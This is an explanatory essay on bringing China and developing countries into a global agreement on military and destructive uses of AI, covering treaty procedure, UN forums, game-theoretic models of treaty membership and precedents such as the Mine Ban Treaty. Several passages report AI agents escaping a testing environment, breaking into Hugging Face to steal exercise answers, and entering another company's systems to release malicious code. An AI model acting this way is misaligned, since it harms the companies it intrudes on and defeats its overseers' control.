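# Including China and developing countries in a global agreement on military and destructive uses of AI

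## Military and destructive uses of AI, and how countries make agreements about them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for many tasks that worry almost nobody, such as clearing landmines or planning the movement of supplies. A smaller group of uses could cause mass harm or remove humans from the decision to kill. These include autonomous weapons (weapons that choose their own targets), AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons, AI help in making biological or chemical weapons, and AI-run cyberattacks on vital services. Diplomats at the United Nations (UN) have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013, and by 2026 many governments, AI companies and campaigners were asking for global rules on one or more of these uses.

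As of December 2026, no binding global agreement deals specifically with any military or destructive use of AI. Older treaties ban biological and chemical weapons regardless of the tools used to make them, and the laws of war apply to an attack whether or not a machine chose the target.

### The four kinds of use

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. UN documents often call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), and campaigners call them "killer robots". For example, a small armed drone might use software to recognise a tank in its camera image and steer into it without an operator approving the strike. Reports differ on how common such weapons are. *From AI to 'killer robots'*, a UN News article published on Global Issues in July 2026, described them as already the norm on the battlefield.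 In November, CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* cited activists who spoke only of select instances, and added that there had been no widespread rollout. The lower estimate is easier to believe, since campaigners for a ban have little reason to understate the numbers.

In AI-aided targeting, software sifts drone footage and other intelligence and proposes what to hit, and a person approves or rejects the proposal. The line between this and an autonomous weapon is thin, because an army could run the same drone with an operator's approval one day and without it the next, and an approval that takes two seconds may provide little oversight. This has led to a long argument over "human control", the principle that people should make the decisions on the use of force. Few governments reject the principle in public, but they disagree on what satisfies it.

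Nuclear command, control and communications are the networks through which a government detects an attack, informs its leaders and sends out launch orders. In the extreme case, AI would launch missiles by itself. More likely, early-warning software that reads satellite and radar data would wrongly report incoming missiles to a leader who has minutes to respond. A human would still decide what to do, but nobody would have time to check the warning. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, named early warning as one of the areas AI is entering, and ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) quotes Geiss as saying it is "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control".

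The fear about biological and chemical weapons is that AI will replace scarce expertise. For example, a small group that keeps failing to grow a dangerous pathogen might get advice from an AI model that would otherwise have required a trained specialist. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raised this danger at a Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Amodei gave a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons as an example of a narrow agreement that all countries could support.

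Something close to an AI-run cyberattack has already happened. AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and agents belonging to OpenAI escaped their testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's co-founder, Clément Delangue, described the breach at the same Council meeting. The attack did not hit a hospital or a power grid, so it is evidence of what agents can do but little evidence of how a hostile user would direct them. Awkwardly for anyone drafting a ban, Hugging Face also used AI to defend itself, and it picked a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to Delangue's account in The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

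Only the nine countries known or believed to have nuclear weapons can put AI into nuclear command. Armies are still the main users of autonomous weapons, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that increasingly autonomous capabilities are coming within reach of armed groups, Yeni Şafak reported. Geiss said armed groups already use AI to plan operations and run logistics. Biological and chemical weapons still require materials and a place to work, but a small group could obtain both. A single person with a computer can attempt a cyberattack.

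Treaties bind states, so what a government has to promise depends on which use of AI an agreement covers. For nuclear command, it only has to make promises about its own conduct. For biological weapons or cyberattacks, it also has to promise to police the companies and people on its territory, which takes laws, inspectors and technical staff that many governments lack.

### From negotiation to a treaty in force

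A treaty goes through several stages, and a country can drop out at any of them. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, governments negotiate a text and then adopt it, which fixes its form and content. At an international conference, adoption requires a two-thirds majority of the countries present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule.

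Countries then sign the treaty, but for most large treaties signing does not yet bind them. It creates a weaker duty to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A country consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, and the time between signing and ratifying lets its government win approval at home and pass the laws the treaty requires. A country that did not sign can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Unless the treaty forbids it, some countries attach a reservation, a statement that a certain provision will not apply to them.

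A treaty becomes binding when it enters into force, and only on the countries that have consented to it. Negotiators commonly set entry into force at a fixed number of ratifications, and they may require that certain countries be among them. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has been in force since January 2021 and has 75 parties, but all nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted its first review conference, as The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reported on 4 December 2026. That day, the parties called on the nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control, but the treaty does not oblige those countries to do so.

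A declaration is usually only a political promise, so a government that breaks one may damage its reputation but has not broken international law. Whether a document is legally binding depends on whether the parties intended to create legal duties, not on its title. The Treaty Collection cites the 1992 Rio Declaration as one that only states aspirations, and the 1984 Joint Declaration of Britain and China on Hong Kong as a full treaty. Diplomats also like the word "instrument", which covers both kinds of text, because it lets them start work before they agree whether the text will be binding.

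The decision rule matters as much as the legal form. Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no participating country objects. A country that dislikes a text can let it through by keeping quiet, but any one government can block it. Majority voting removes this veto, but it also allows a majority to pass a text over the objections of the countries whose weapons it concerns.

### Three bodies that deal with the question

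The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs describes it as a framework with separate protocols, five so far, on weapons such as blinding lasers and mines. The treaty's parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and decide by consensus.

Each of the 193 UN members has one vote in the General Assembly, whose First Committee handles disarmament. The Assembly can pass resolutions by majority, but its resolutions on weapons are non-binding recommendations.

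The UN Security Council has 15 members and is responsible for maintaining international peace and security. It can make decisions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto them. The Stimson Center observes that this permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945.

The same proposal can get very different results in two of these forums. In October 2026 the First Committee approved a resolution in which, by the Red Cross's count, 163 states called for negotiations on autonomous weapons. A month later, despite that support, the parties to the CCW gave themselves two more years to work out an instrument and left its legal status open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

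### Who the parties are

The United States and China lead the development of AI, but they publicly disagree about how to govern it. At the September 2026 Council meeting, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulatory body and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing best practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Their positions are closer on particular weapons. When the General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, the United States voted against it and China abstained. The two governments also discuss AI directly, most recently when presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026.

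Other military powers and arms makers have as much at stake. Russia and Israel joined the United States in voting against that resolution, and Turkey abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. These positions can change from one vote to the next. When the Assembly voted on autonomous weapons a year earlier, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia were against. Israel, India and Ukraine abstained, while the United States neither opposed the text nor abstained. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) noted that many of the countries that opposed the earlier text or abstained were investing heavily in autonomous weapons for use in the air, on land and at sea.

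Countries divide differently over nuclear command. In the same December 2025 session, the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Six of the nine votes against came from nuclear-armed countries (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea). A government may vote no because it dislikes the wording or the forum, so the votes don't prove that any of them wants to let a machine make launch decisions. They do show that even a large majority can settle little without the countries that own the weapons. France voted against this text, then nine months later convened the Council meeting on AI and called there for an international framework to regulate it.

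"Developing countries" has no single legal definition. The most useful marker at the UN is membership of the Group of 77, which 77 developing countries founded in 1964 and which by its own account now has 134 members. They make up more than two thirds of the UN's members and, according to the World Economic Forum (2023), about 80% of the world's population. Some members, including India, Pakistan and North Korea, have nuclear weapons, while many others have little or no AI industry. China is not a full member, but it often issues joint statements with the group under the name "Group of 77 and China". It presents itself as a developing country, although it ranks second, or close to first, in AI.

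AI companies cannot sign treaties, but they build the systems that an agreement would have to cover, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both addressed the Security Council in September 2026. Governments are therefore unlikely to negotiate without hearing from the companies.

### Two claims about a global agreement

Many people who want an agreement hold that it works only if it includes every major actor, meaning every country whose absence would let the restricted activity continue at a scale that matters. Which countries these are depends on the activity. They argue that an army will not give up a weapon that its rival keeps, and that a ban on AI help for weapon makers does little good if they can work from a country that never joined. In a 2024 resolution on chemical weapons, as summarised in the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military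 Domain*, the General Assembly held that the aims of the Chemical Weapons Convention will not be fully realised while even one state that could possess or produce such weapons stays outside it.

Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty would dispute that. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued in December 2026 that the treaty's conference had affected the nuclear powers despite their boycott. She pointed to a British inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and a wider French compensation law for test victims. Both measures benefit the people concerned, but they don't change the weapons Britain and France hold today. An agreement on military AI would have to change the weapons countries hold.

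The other claim is that developing countries should help lead. In 2023, China's ambassador asked at the Security Council that they "continuously enhance their representation, voice and rights of decision-making" on AI, the South China Morning Post reported. China has since set up an intergovernmental AI organisation in Shanghai. Developing countries also argue for a larger role. At the Council in September 2026, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, objected to being a mere recipient of standards that others had written, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*.

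The case for including developing countries is partly about fairness, which holds whether or not including them makes an agreement work better, and partly practical. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that some developing countries had suspected that talk of AI safety was a way to keep the technology from them. Governments that think so have little reason to ratify an agreement, or to spend scarce money enforcing it, unless they helped write the rules.

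The two claims can also conflict. Closed talks among the nine nuclear-armed governments would include every country that matters for nuclear command but leave out nearly all developing countries. Developing countries can decide a vote in the UN General Assembly, but the nuclear powers can ignore the result.

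## Deciding which countries an agreement cannot work without

The claim that an agreement works only with every major actor in it rests on an argument with three steps, and each can fail on its own:

1. A country that stays outside keeps the restricted weapon or tool, and so gains an edge over the countries that give it up.
2. The countries inside fear that edge.
3. They therefore refuse to restrain themselves, or they join and later leave.

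If all three steps hold, an agreement without a major actor either never starts or falls apart. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, summarised this problem in February 2026 at a summit in Spain on responsible military AI. He said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated. Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use* reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the summit's declaration. Ukraine signed while fighting a war against one of the strongest military powers outside the pledge. Fear of a rival did not keep it from signing, though the pledge was non-binding and so constrained it little.

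People often confuse this argument with a separate one about reach. The Indian Express opinion article *AI global governance needs China to sign on* points out that Chinese AI models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, where rules for Western developers would not apply to them. It adds that a scheme without China would become a Western club and invite a rival set of Chinese standards. A ban that didn't cover Chinese models would miss much of the activity, even if nobody feared China.

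### Why some countries restrain themselves while others do not

No court or police force can make a country join a treaty, so *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies treaties that hold together without one. In such a treaty, no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. That paper is about pollution, but *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) reduces the problem to a few lines of arithmetic that apply equally well to weapons.

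Suppose ten countries could each give up some weapon. A country that does so loses 3.5, in money or military advantage, but makes the world a little safer, which is worth 1 to every country, including itself. A country acting alone would lose 3.5 and gain 1, so none acts alone. If all ten gave up the weapon, each would gain 10 and lose 3.5, for a net gain of 6.5 each and 65 in total.

Suppose four of ten countries sign a treaty. Each member receives 4 and gives up 3.5, so it gains 0.5. If one of them left, the remaining three would each receive 3 and give up 3.5, so they would do better to drop the treaty. The country that left would then get nothing, so it has no reason to leave. A fifth country has no reason to join, because it already receives 4 without giving anything up, and joining would leave it with 1.5 (5 minus 3.5). The treaty therefore stays at four members, who gain 0.5 each,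 while the six outsiders gain 4 each. The total gain is 26, compared with 65 if all ten joined.

The first step of the argument for including everyone is true here, because an outsider does eight times as well as a member. The third step is false, because four countries still restrain themselves. When four do so, each gains at least as much as it gives up.

A clause that the treaty starts only when all ten countries have joined would not be believable. It is meant to make any country that refuses lose the 6.5 it could have had. But if one country refused, it would gain 9, and the other nine would still gain 5.5 each by going ahead without it, so everyone can see that the nine would rewrite the clause. Punishment after a treaty has started has the same weakness. The only penalty available in this example is for the other members to take up the weapon again, and nine members would hurt themselves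 too much by doing that. With four members the threat is credible, because if one left, the other three would be better off giving up the treaty.

Barrett's general rule is that the number of members will be the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by the benefit of one act of restraint. Here that is 3.5 divided by 1, rounded up to 4. Changing the cost gives an uncomfortable result:

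| Cost of restraint to each country | Countries that join | Total gain | Total gain if all ten joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Every country joins only in the last row, where the treaty achieves almost nothing. As Barrett puts it, the international system is least able to sustain cooperation when countries need it most. A treaty that every country joins may therefore be one that requires little of its members or brings them little benefit.

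Barrett acknowledges that real countries are not all alike, and for weapons this matters a great deal. A country next to a hostile army loses more by giving up a weapon than a country surrounded by friends does. Suppose that one of the four members borders an armed outsider, so that it loses 5 from restraint instead of 3.5. Membership now leaves it worse off by 1 on balance, and it quits. Three members are too few to continue, but any of the outsiders would gain 0.5 by taking the empty place, so the treaty can survive without the threatened country.

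### When one holdout does ruin the agreement

Now suppose one rule changes, so that restraint brings no benefit unless all ten countries take part, in which case each receives 6. Each country still loses 3.5 by restraining itself, so each gains 2.5 overall if all ten join. If one stays out, the other nine each lose 3.5 and would abandon restraint at once. In this case, the agreement does need every country.

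The campaign against smallpox came close to needing every country. Countries could stop vaccinating only once the disease had disappeared everywhere, because any country where it still spread could have reinfected the rest. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and a rich country that had ignored Somalia would have had to keep vaccinating its own people.

In the all-or-nothing case, a holdout gains nothing by staying out and forfeits the 2.5 it would have had inside. The clause that the treaty starts only when everyone has joined also becomes believable, because nine countries have no reason to go ahead without the tenth. Barrett (2013) similarly concluded that a treaty to avoid climate catastrophe can easily coordinate countries if they know exactly where the danger line is and avoiding it is worth much more than it costs. Treaties typically fail when the net benefit is smaller.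 They also do badly when nobody knows where the line is, which is the usual situation with AI.

An agreement that needs all ten countries can still fail if one of them cares little about the result. If the tenth country values the result at 2 instead of 6, it loses 1.5 by joining and will stay out. The other nine would gain 22.5 in total, so they could easily cover its loss. Drafters who insist on full membership should therefore expect to compensate countries like this one.

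Both versions of the example assume that a country loses by holding back. This is wrong for some dangers, because the country that races ahead is also likely to be hurt. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two AI firms that each choose how fast to develop their systems while safety research advances at a fixed speed. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome, and the leading firm slows down without any treaty, even while the other firm is still catching up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what the firms expect of each other.

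Suppose two evenly matched firms would see profits grow by 10% a year if they raced and by 5% if they kept to the pace of safety research. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, both do better by slowing down once the yearly risk of disaster from racing is above about 5%. Without an agreement, the risk must be at least that high before they slow down, because either firm could still profit by pulling ahead alone. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might extend to competition between the United States and China. They also found that restraint is harder to sustain when each firm can hide its progress for a while, and armies hide much more than firms do.

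A country that expects to win a race faces a similar calculation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that a country with an 80% chance of winning may still gain by signing a treaty, if the prize is not too large and the chance that the race ends in catastrophe is not too small. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, is more pessimistic and holds that past arms control succeeded only between equals. That is too strong, since the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which almost every country has joined, let five countries keep nuclear weapons while all its other members promised never to get them. But Mahmood's claim fits the agreements that limited American and Soviet missiles fairly well, and those are the closest precedent for a deal between Washington and Beijing.

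### Wide and shallow, or narrow and deep

Negotiators who insist on including every country can often get them to join by asking less of them. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) gives the UN climate convention as the extreme case. At the time, all but four countries belonged to it and compliance was perfect, but it did not require any of them to cut emissions. Its successor, the Kyoto Protocol, required cuts from some countries, and the United States stayed out, partly because it worried that polluting industries would move to countries without limits.

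In the 1990s, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom suspected that countries comply with treaties so reliably because they avoid signing demanding ones. They also argued that groups that start small end up cooperating more deeply than groups that start large, because each country that joins and wants a looser rule loosens the common rule. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates their reasoning with eleven countries, ordered from the one that wants the strictest rule to the one that wants the loosest. If all eleven vote on a single rule, the sixth country's preference wins. If only the five strictest form a treaty, the third country's preference wins, and the rule is much stricter.

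Stricter terms may have reduced participation at the summits on military AI. Around 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a modest "blueprint for action" at the earlier meetings in The Hague and Seoul. The 2026 text set out 20 principles that were more concrete, and only 35 countries signed it. Yasmin Afina of the UN's disarmament research institute, who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Disputes between the United States and its European allies also kept some countries from signing, so the stricter text explains only part of the drop.

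Gilligan argues, in reply to Downs and his co-authors, that the trade-off exists only if every member must follow the same rule. If a treaty can set different duties for different members, a lax country can join with a light duty while the strict countries keep their heavy ones. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, worked this way. Excluding a reluctant country from such a treaty loses only the small restraint it would have accepted. This matters for an AI agreement that hopes to include both China and small developing countries, since their situations have so little in common. But some rules are hard to vary between countries. For example, a requirement that a human decide on every nuclear launch would be hard to relax for some countries without defeating its purpose.

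Barrett argued in 2002 that countries will often do better with a modest treaty that all of them join than with a demanding one that a few join. This is most likely when the total cost of restraint falls as more countries share it. Policing dangerous biology fits this condition, because common standards and shared information reduce everyone's work. Weapons fit it much less well, because an army does not save money when a neighbouring country also gives up its drones.

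### Two treaties that test the argument

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty is the best-known agreement that went ahead without the great powers. It bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. Canada and a group of mostly smaller countries pushed it through without the United States, Russia or China, and none of the three has joined. India, Pakistan, Israel and Iran also stayed out.

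More than 160 countries did join the Mine Ban Treaty, and together they destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The number of countries producing antipersonnel mines fell from more than 50 to about a dozen. Landmine Monitor, an annual survey by campaigners, recorded over 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants of war in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013. The treaty accounts for only part of that fall, because some wars had also ended and teams had cleared mines. The count has since risen, mainly because of new wars, and passed 6,000 in 2024.

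The treaty also had some influence on countries that had not joined, but an outsider that changes its behaviour for the sake of its reputation can easily change it back. In 2014 the United States promised to give up anti-personnel mines everywhere except the Korean peninsula. It dropped the promise in 2020, restored it in 2022, and sent mines to Ukraine in 2024.

No country left the Mine Ban Treaty for a quarter of a century, although Russia kept its mines throughout. Then in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which had laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. Ukraine, which the treaty does not allow to withdraw during a war, announced that it was suspending its membership. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay.

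The argument about fear held for five countries but not for roughly 160 others. Those five are the members that would most need the weapon, so the others' staying would do little to reassure them. The comparison with AI is also limited, because most armies could replace anti-personnel mines with something else, while many now expect to depend on drones. Giving up autonomy in weapons is therefore likely to be harder and to worry more members.

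The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly violated it. It was a founding member and one of the three countries that formally looked after the treaty, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. By the time the treaty entered into force in 1975, Moscow was already expanding a secret weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992.

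The Biological Weapons Convention included the major powers, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from running the largest biological weapons programme in history. It has no provision for inspections, partly because governments and companies have feared that inspectors would see their secrets. Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat and later moved to the United States, wrote that Soviet scientists believed the Americans were cheating too, even though both countries were members.

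The United States had ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, before the treaty existed and without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. American officials accused the Soviet Union of cheating throughout the 1980s, but the United States did not restart its programme or leave the convention. It had nuclear weapons, and biological weapons are hard to aim and can infect the side that uses them. The third step of the argument fails when the forbidden weapon is worth little to the countries that give it up.

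Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* distinguishes participation, which means joining a treaty, from compliance, which means keeping it. The Mine Ban Treaty lacked participation by the great powers, but its members mostly complied. The Biological Weapons Convention had that participation but lacked compliance. A negotiator who focuses only on signatures may end up with a treaty whose members don't comply.

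### The necessary countries for each use

The list of major actors comes out very differently for four of the things that a global agreement might restrict.

| What the agreement restricts | Countries it cannot work without | Effect of one holdout |
|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear launch decisions | The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea | Leaves the risk from that country's own arsenal |
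| Autonomous weapons | The main makers, and buyers that have armed rivals | Drives away the members that might have to fight it |
| Dangerous abilities of advanced AI models | The United States and China, then the countries that supply chips | Can spread the ability worldwide if it releases a model openly |
| Biological weapons | Nearly every country | Leaves somewhere for a secret laboratory to work |

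An agreement to keep nuclear launch under human control concerns the nine countries that have nuclear weapons, and that list grows only if another country builds them. The agreement would be worth having without all nine, because each arsenal kept under human control removes one source of accidental war. The United States and Russia alone have close to nine tenths of the world's warheads. Governments also have their own reason for restraint, since a mistaken launch by a machine would probably bring retaliation. The exception is a country that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a largely automatic system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if that happened, and a smaller nuclear power with a few vulnerable missiles might want the same. The United States and China have already moved without the other seven. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans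 in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that the two presidents want humans involved in all major military AI decisions, though neither government has explained how this will work.

A full list of the countries that matter to an agreement on autonomous weapons would include the United States, China, Russia, Israel, Turkey, Iran, Ukraine, India, South Korea and several European countries as makers, and many more as buyers. Buyers matter because the technology has been on sale for decades. Israel has sold the Harpy, which circles over an area and dives at radar transmitters without an operator's approval, to China, India, South Korea and Turkey. The list also changes quickly. Ukraine had a small drone industry before 2022 and built well over a million drones in 2024, though people steered most of them.

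Asking each government whom it fears makes more sense than drawing up a single list. The United States will watch China and Russia, India will watch China and Pakistan, and Pakistan will watch India, so each country's decision depends on another's. Brazil has no such neighbour and could accept strict limits now. A treaty could therefore start in calm regions and still do something useful, as the mine treaty did, but it would have little effect on the wars in which armies use these weapons. Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute, considers a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now. According to Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, Geiss would like Washington and Beijing to discuss a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define. That would address the rivalry between the United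 States and China but not the others.

**Advanced models** are general-purpose AI systems that could help someone attack a power grid or design a pathogen. Only the United States and China build them at the frontier, so the list of essential countries is short. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the two could make a deal and bring in their allies, and warns that this gets harder as development spreads to more places. A draft treaty against building superintelligence, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would at first put the two in charge of its governing council, which would be kept small so that it could react quickly. Both works concern limits on AI development as a whole, which is a much bigger demand than a ban on certain uses, but their reasoning about which countries matter also applies to such a ban.

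This is also the closest case to the all-or-nothing example, because if either China or the United States lets a company publish a dangerous model for anyone to download, the other's restraint achieves little. Both countries are therefore necessary, and no others are yet, except as suppliers. Robert Trager (2026), an AI governance researcher at Oxford, lists the countries whose exports AI developers need: the Netherlands for the machines that print chips, Germany for optics, South Korea for memory, and Japan and Taiwan for chipmaking materials. Trager proposes starting a standards body without waiting for China and the United States, and expects both to join if their trading partners do. The proposal is based on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and grew from 16 members to 40. That precedent is weaker than it sounds, because the United States backed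 the task force from the beginning. There is no example yet of trading partners drawing both of the countries that dominate a technology into such a body.

An agreement on the use of AI to make biological weapons needs nearly every country, because a pathogen released in one place can reach all the others, and a small group could work in any country whose government isn't monitoring for this. Joining a treaty doesn't by itself stop such a group. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make anthrax and botulinum weapons in Japan, which had ratified the Biological Weapons Convention a decade earlier. The attempt failed because the cult's scientists made mistakes of a kind that AI advice might prevent.

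The countries needed for an agreement on AI and biological weapons depend on what it regulates. To stop AI models from giving advice on making such weapons, it needs the few countries that build the models. To supervise laboratories and companies that sell made-to-order DNA, it needs almost every government, including many that will never train an advanced model, and even a poor country with one badly supervised laboratory becomes a major participant.

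## Choosing which uses of AI to restrict first

Each restriction needs a different set of countries, so negotiators have to decide what to restrict before they can decide whom to invite. They could aim for a broad agreement on dangerous AI as a whole, or a narrow one on a few acts that no government defends.

### A broad agreement or a narrow one

A broad agreement would regulate the AI models themselves, perhaps by requiring developers to test every advanced model and hold back any that fail. The same model may help one person grow a pathogen and another attack a power grid, and a single set of tests could check for both dangers. Such an agreement could also cover accidents. Nobody ordered OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, so a treaty that only forbade attacks would not have applied to the break-in.

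A narrow agreement is easier to write because the drafters don't have to define "dangerous AI", and any definition would soon be out of date. Governments also give up little by signing it. But they have already outlawed many of the acts that no government defends, and Barrett's calculations suggest that a treaty may change little if its members give up little by joining. A good test of a proposed ban is to ask what a country would have to do differently after joining.

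Nuclear testing is a useful precedent. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated for years over a ban on all tests but could not agree on inspections. In 1963 they settled for banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Radioactive fallout dropped sharply. But testing moved underground, the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before, and the 1996 treaty against all tests has still not entered into force. A narrow AI ban should therefore be worth having on its own, since a broader agreement may not follow for decades.

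### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France called the Security Council meeting because AI systems had escaped their developers' control that summer. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, cited two sets of accidents in an October 2026 article, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle*. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to an exercise OpenAI had set them. Versions of Anthropic's Claude had entered another company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) described the meeting as the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

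Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, named three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. A ban on particular uses can address only misuse. Bengio took the broad approach, asking for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting system and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also wanted governments to license the most advanced systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

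Xinhua reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed the narrow ban on using AI to develop biological weapons along with two other measures. One would give governments ways to assess what advanced models can do and to verify each other's commitments. The other would set common standards for testing models and create a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked for common standards and fast incident reports, as well as secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to share news of new vulnerabilities.

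The ban could be a single paragraph in a treaty, but the tests and reports need an organisation, or at least a network of national ones, to write the standards and receive the reports. Both executives also have a commercial interest in mandatory testing, since a company that pays for careful testing would like its rivals to pay for it too. Their support is therefore weak evidence that governments will agree.

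The United States refused any global governance of AI. On 22 September, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated this to the Council. Between them they gave four reasons:

- Elected legislatures should make the rules for their own people. Kratsios said American lawmakers would do so and urged other countries to do the same.
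- Governments don't understand the technology well enough. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," Kratsios said, in The Indian Express' account.
- The United States already has what it needs. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* lists tests with the leading AI companies, clearinghouses for software vulnerabilities and existing law enforcement powers.
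- The country is in a race. Trump said it was ahead of China "by a lot", and that whoever won in this technology would win overall.

The objection that governments know too little about AI to restrict it is the easiest to answer, because shared testing is one way they could learn. The objection that regulation should be left to national laws is weakest for dangers that cross borders, such as a pathogen. The race to develop AI is a serious objection to anything that slows development, but a ban on using AI for biological weapons would slow it very little.

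The refusal also predated that day's proposals. In September 2025, Kratsios told the Council that the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. But the administration was rejecting a global regulator, and it has accepted some narrower steps. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz 2026) reported that before President Xi's visit that week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington and Beijing had discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. This administration might accept a restriction that needs no new institution, but it would almost certainly reject Bengio's licensing plan.

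According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, and it called at the meeting for AI not to become a "rich countries' and rich people's game". Britain plans to seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

### Human control of nuclear launch

Several nuclear powers have already accepted this restriction in some form. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision itself. SACPA's *AI innovation must serve humanity, not undermine it, cautions UN* (2025) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has said nuclear decisions must always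 remain with humans.

The argument is about how much of the system the promise covers. The 2024 wording covers only the decision to use the weapons. The 2022 pledge includes the word "informing", so it also covers at least some of the early-warning software, which is the more likely source of danger. The General Assembly resolution of December 2025 covered command systems as a whole. All three countries that made the 2022 pledge voted against it, probably in part because they don't want to describe their warning systems to anyone.

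A ban on letting AI launch missiles would be easy to sign but would probably change nothing in most of the nine nuclear-armed countries. Drafters could achieve more with a rule that an AI warning may not be presented to a leader as a confirmed attack until a different kind of sensor has also detected the attack. The United States has long looked for confirmation from both satellites and radar. The rule would require countries with fewer sensors to build or buy more, so they might object to the cost.

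### Autonomous weapons

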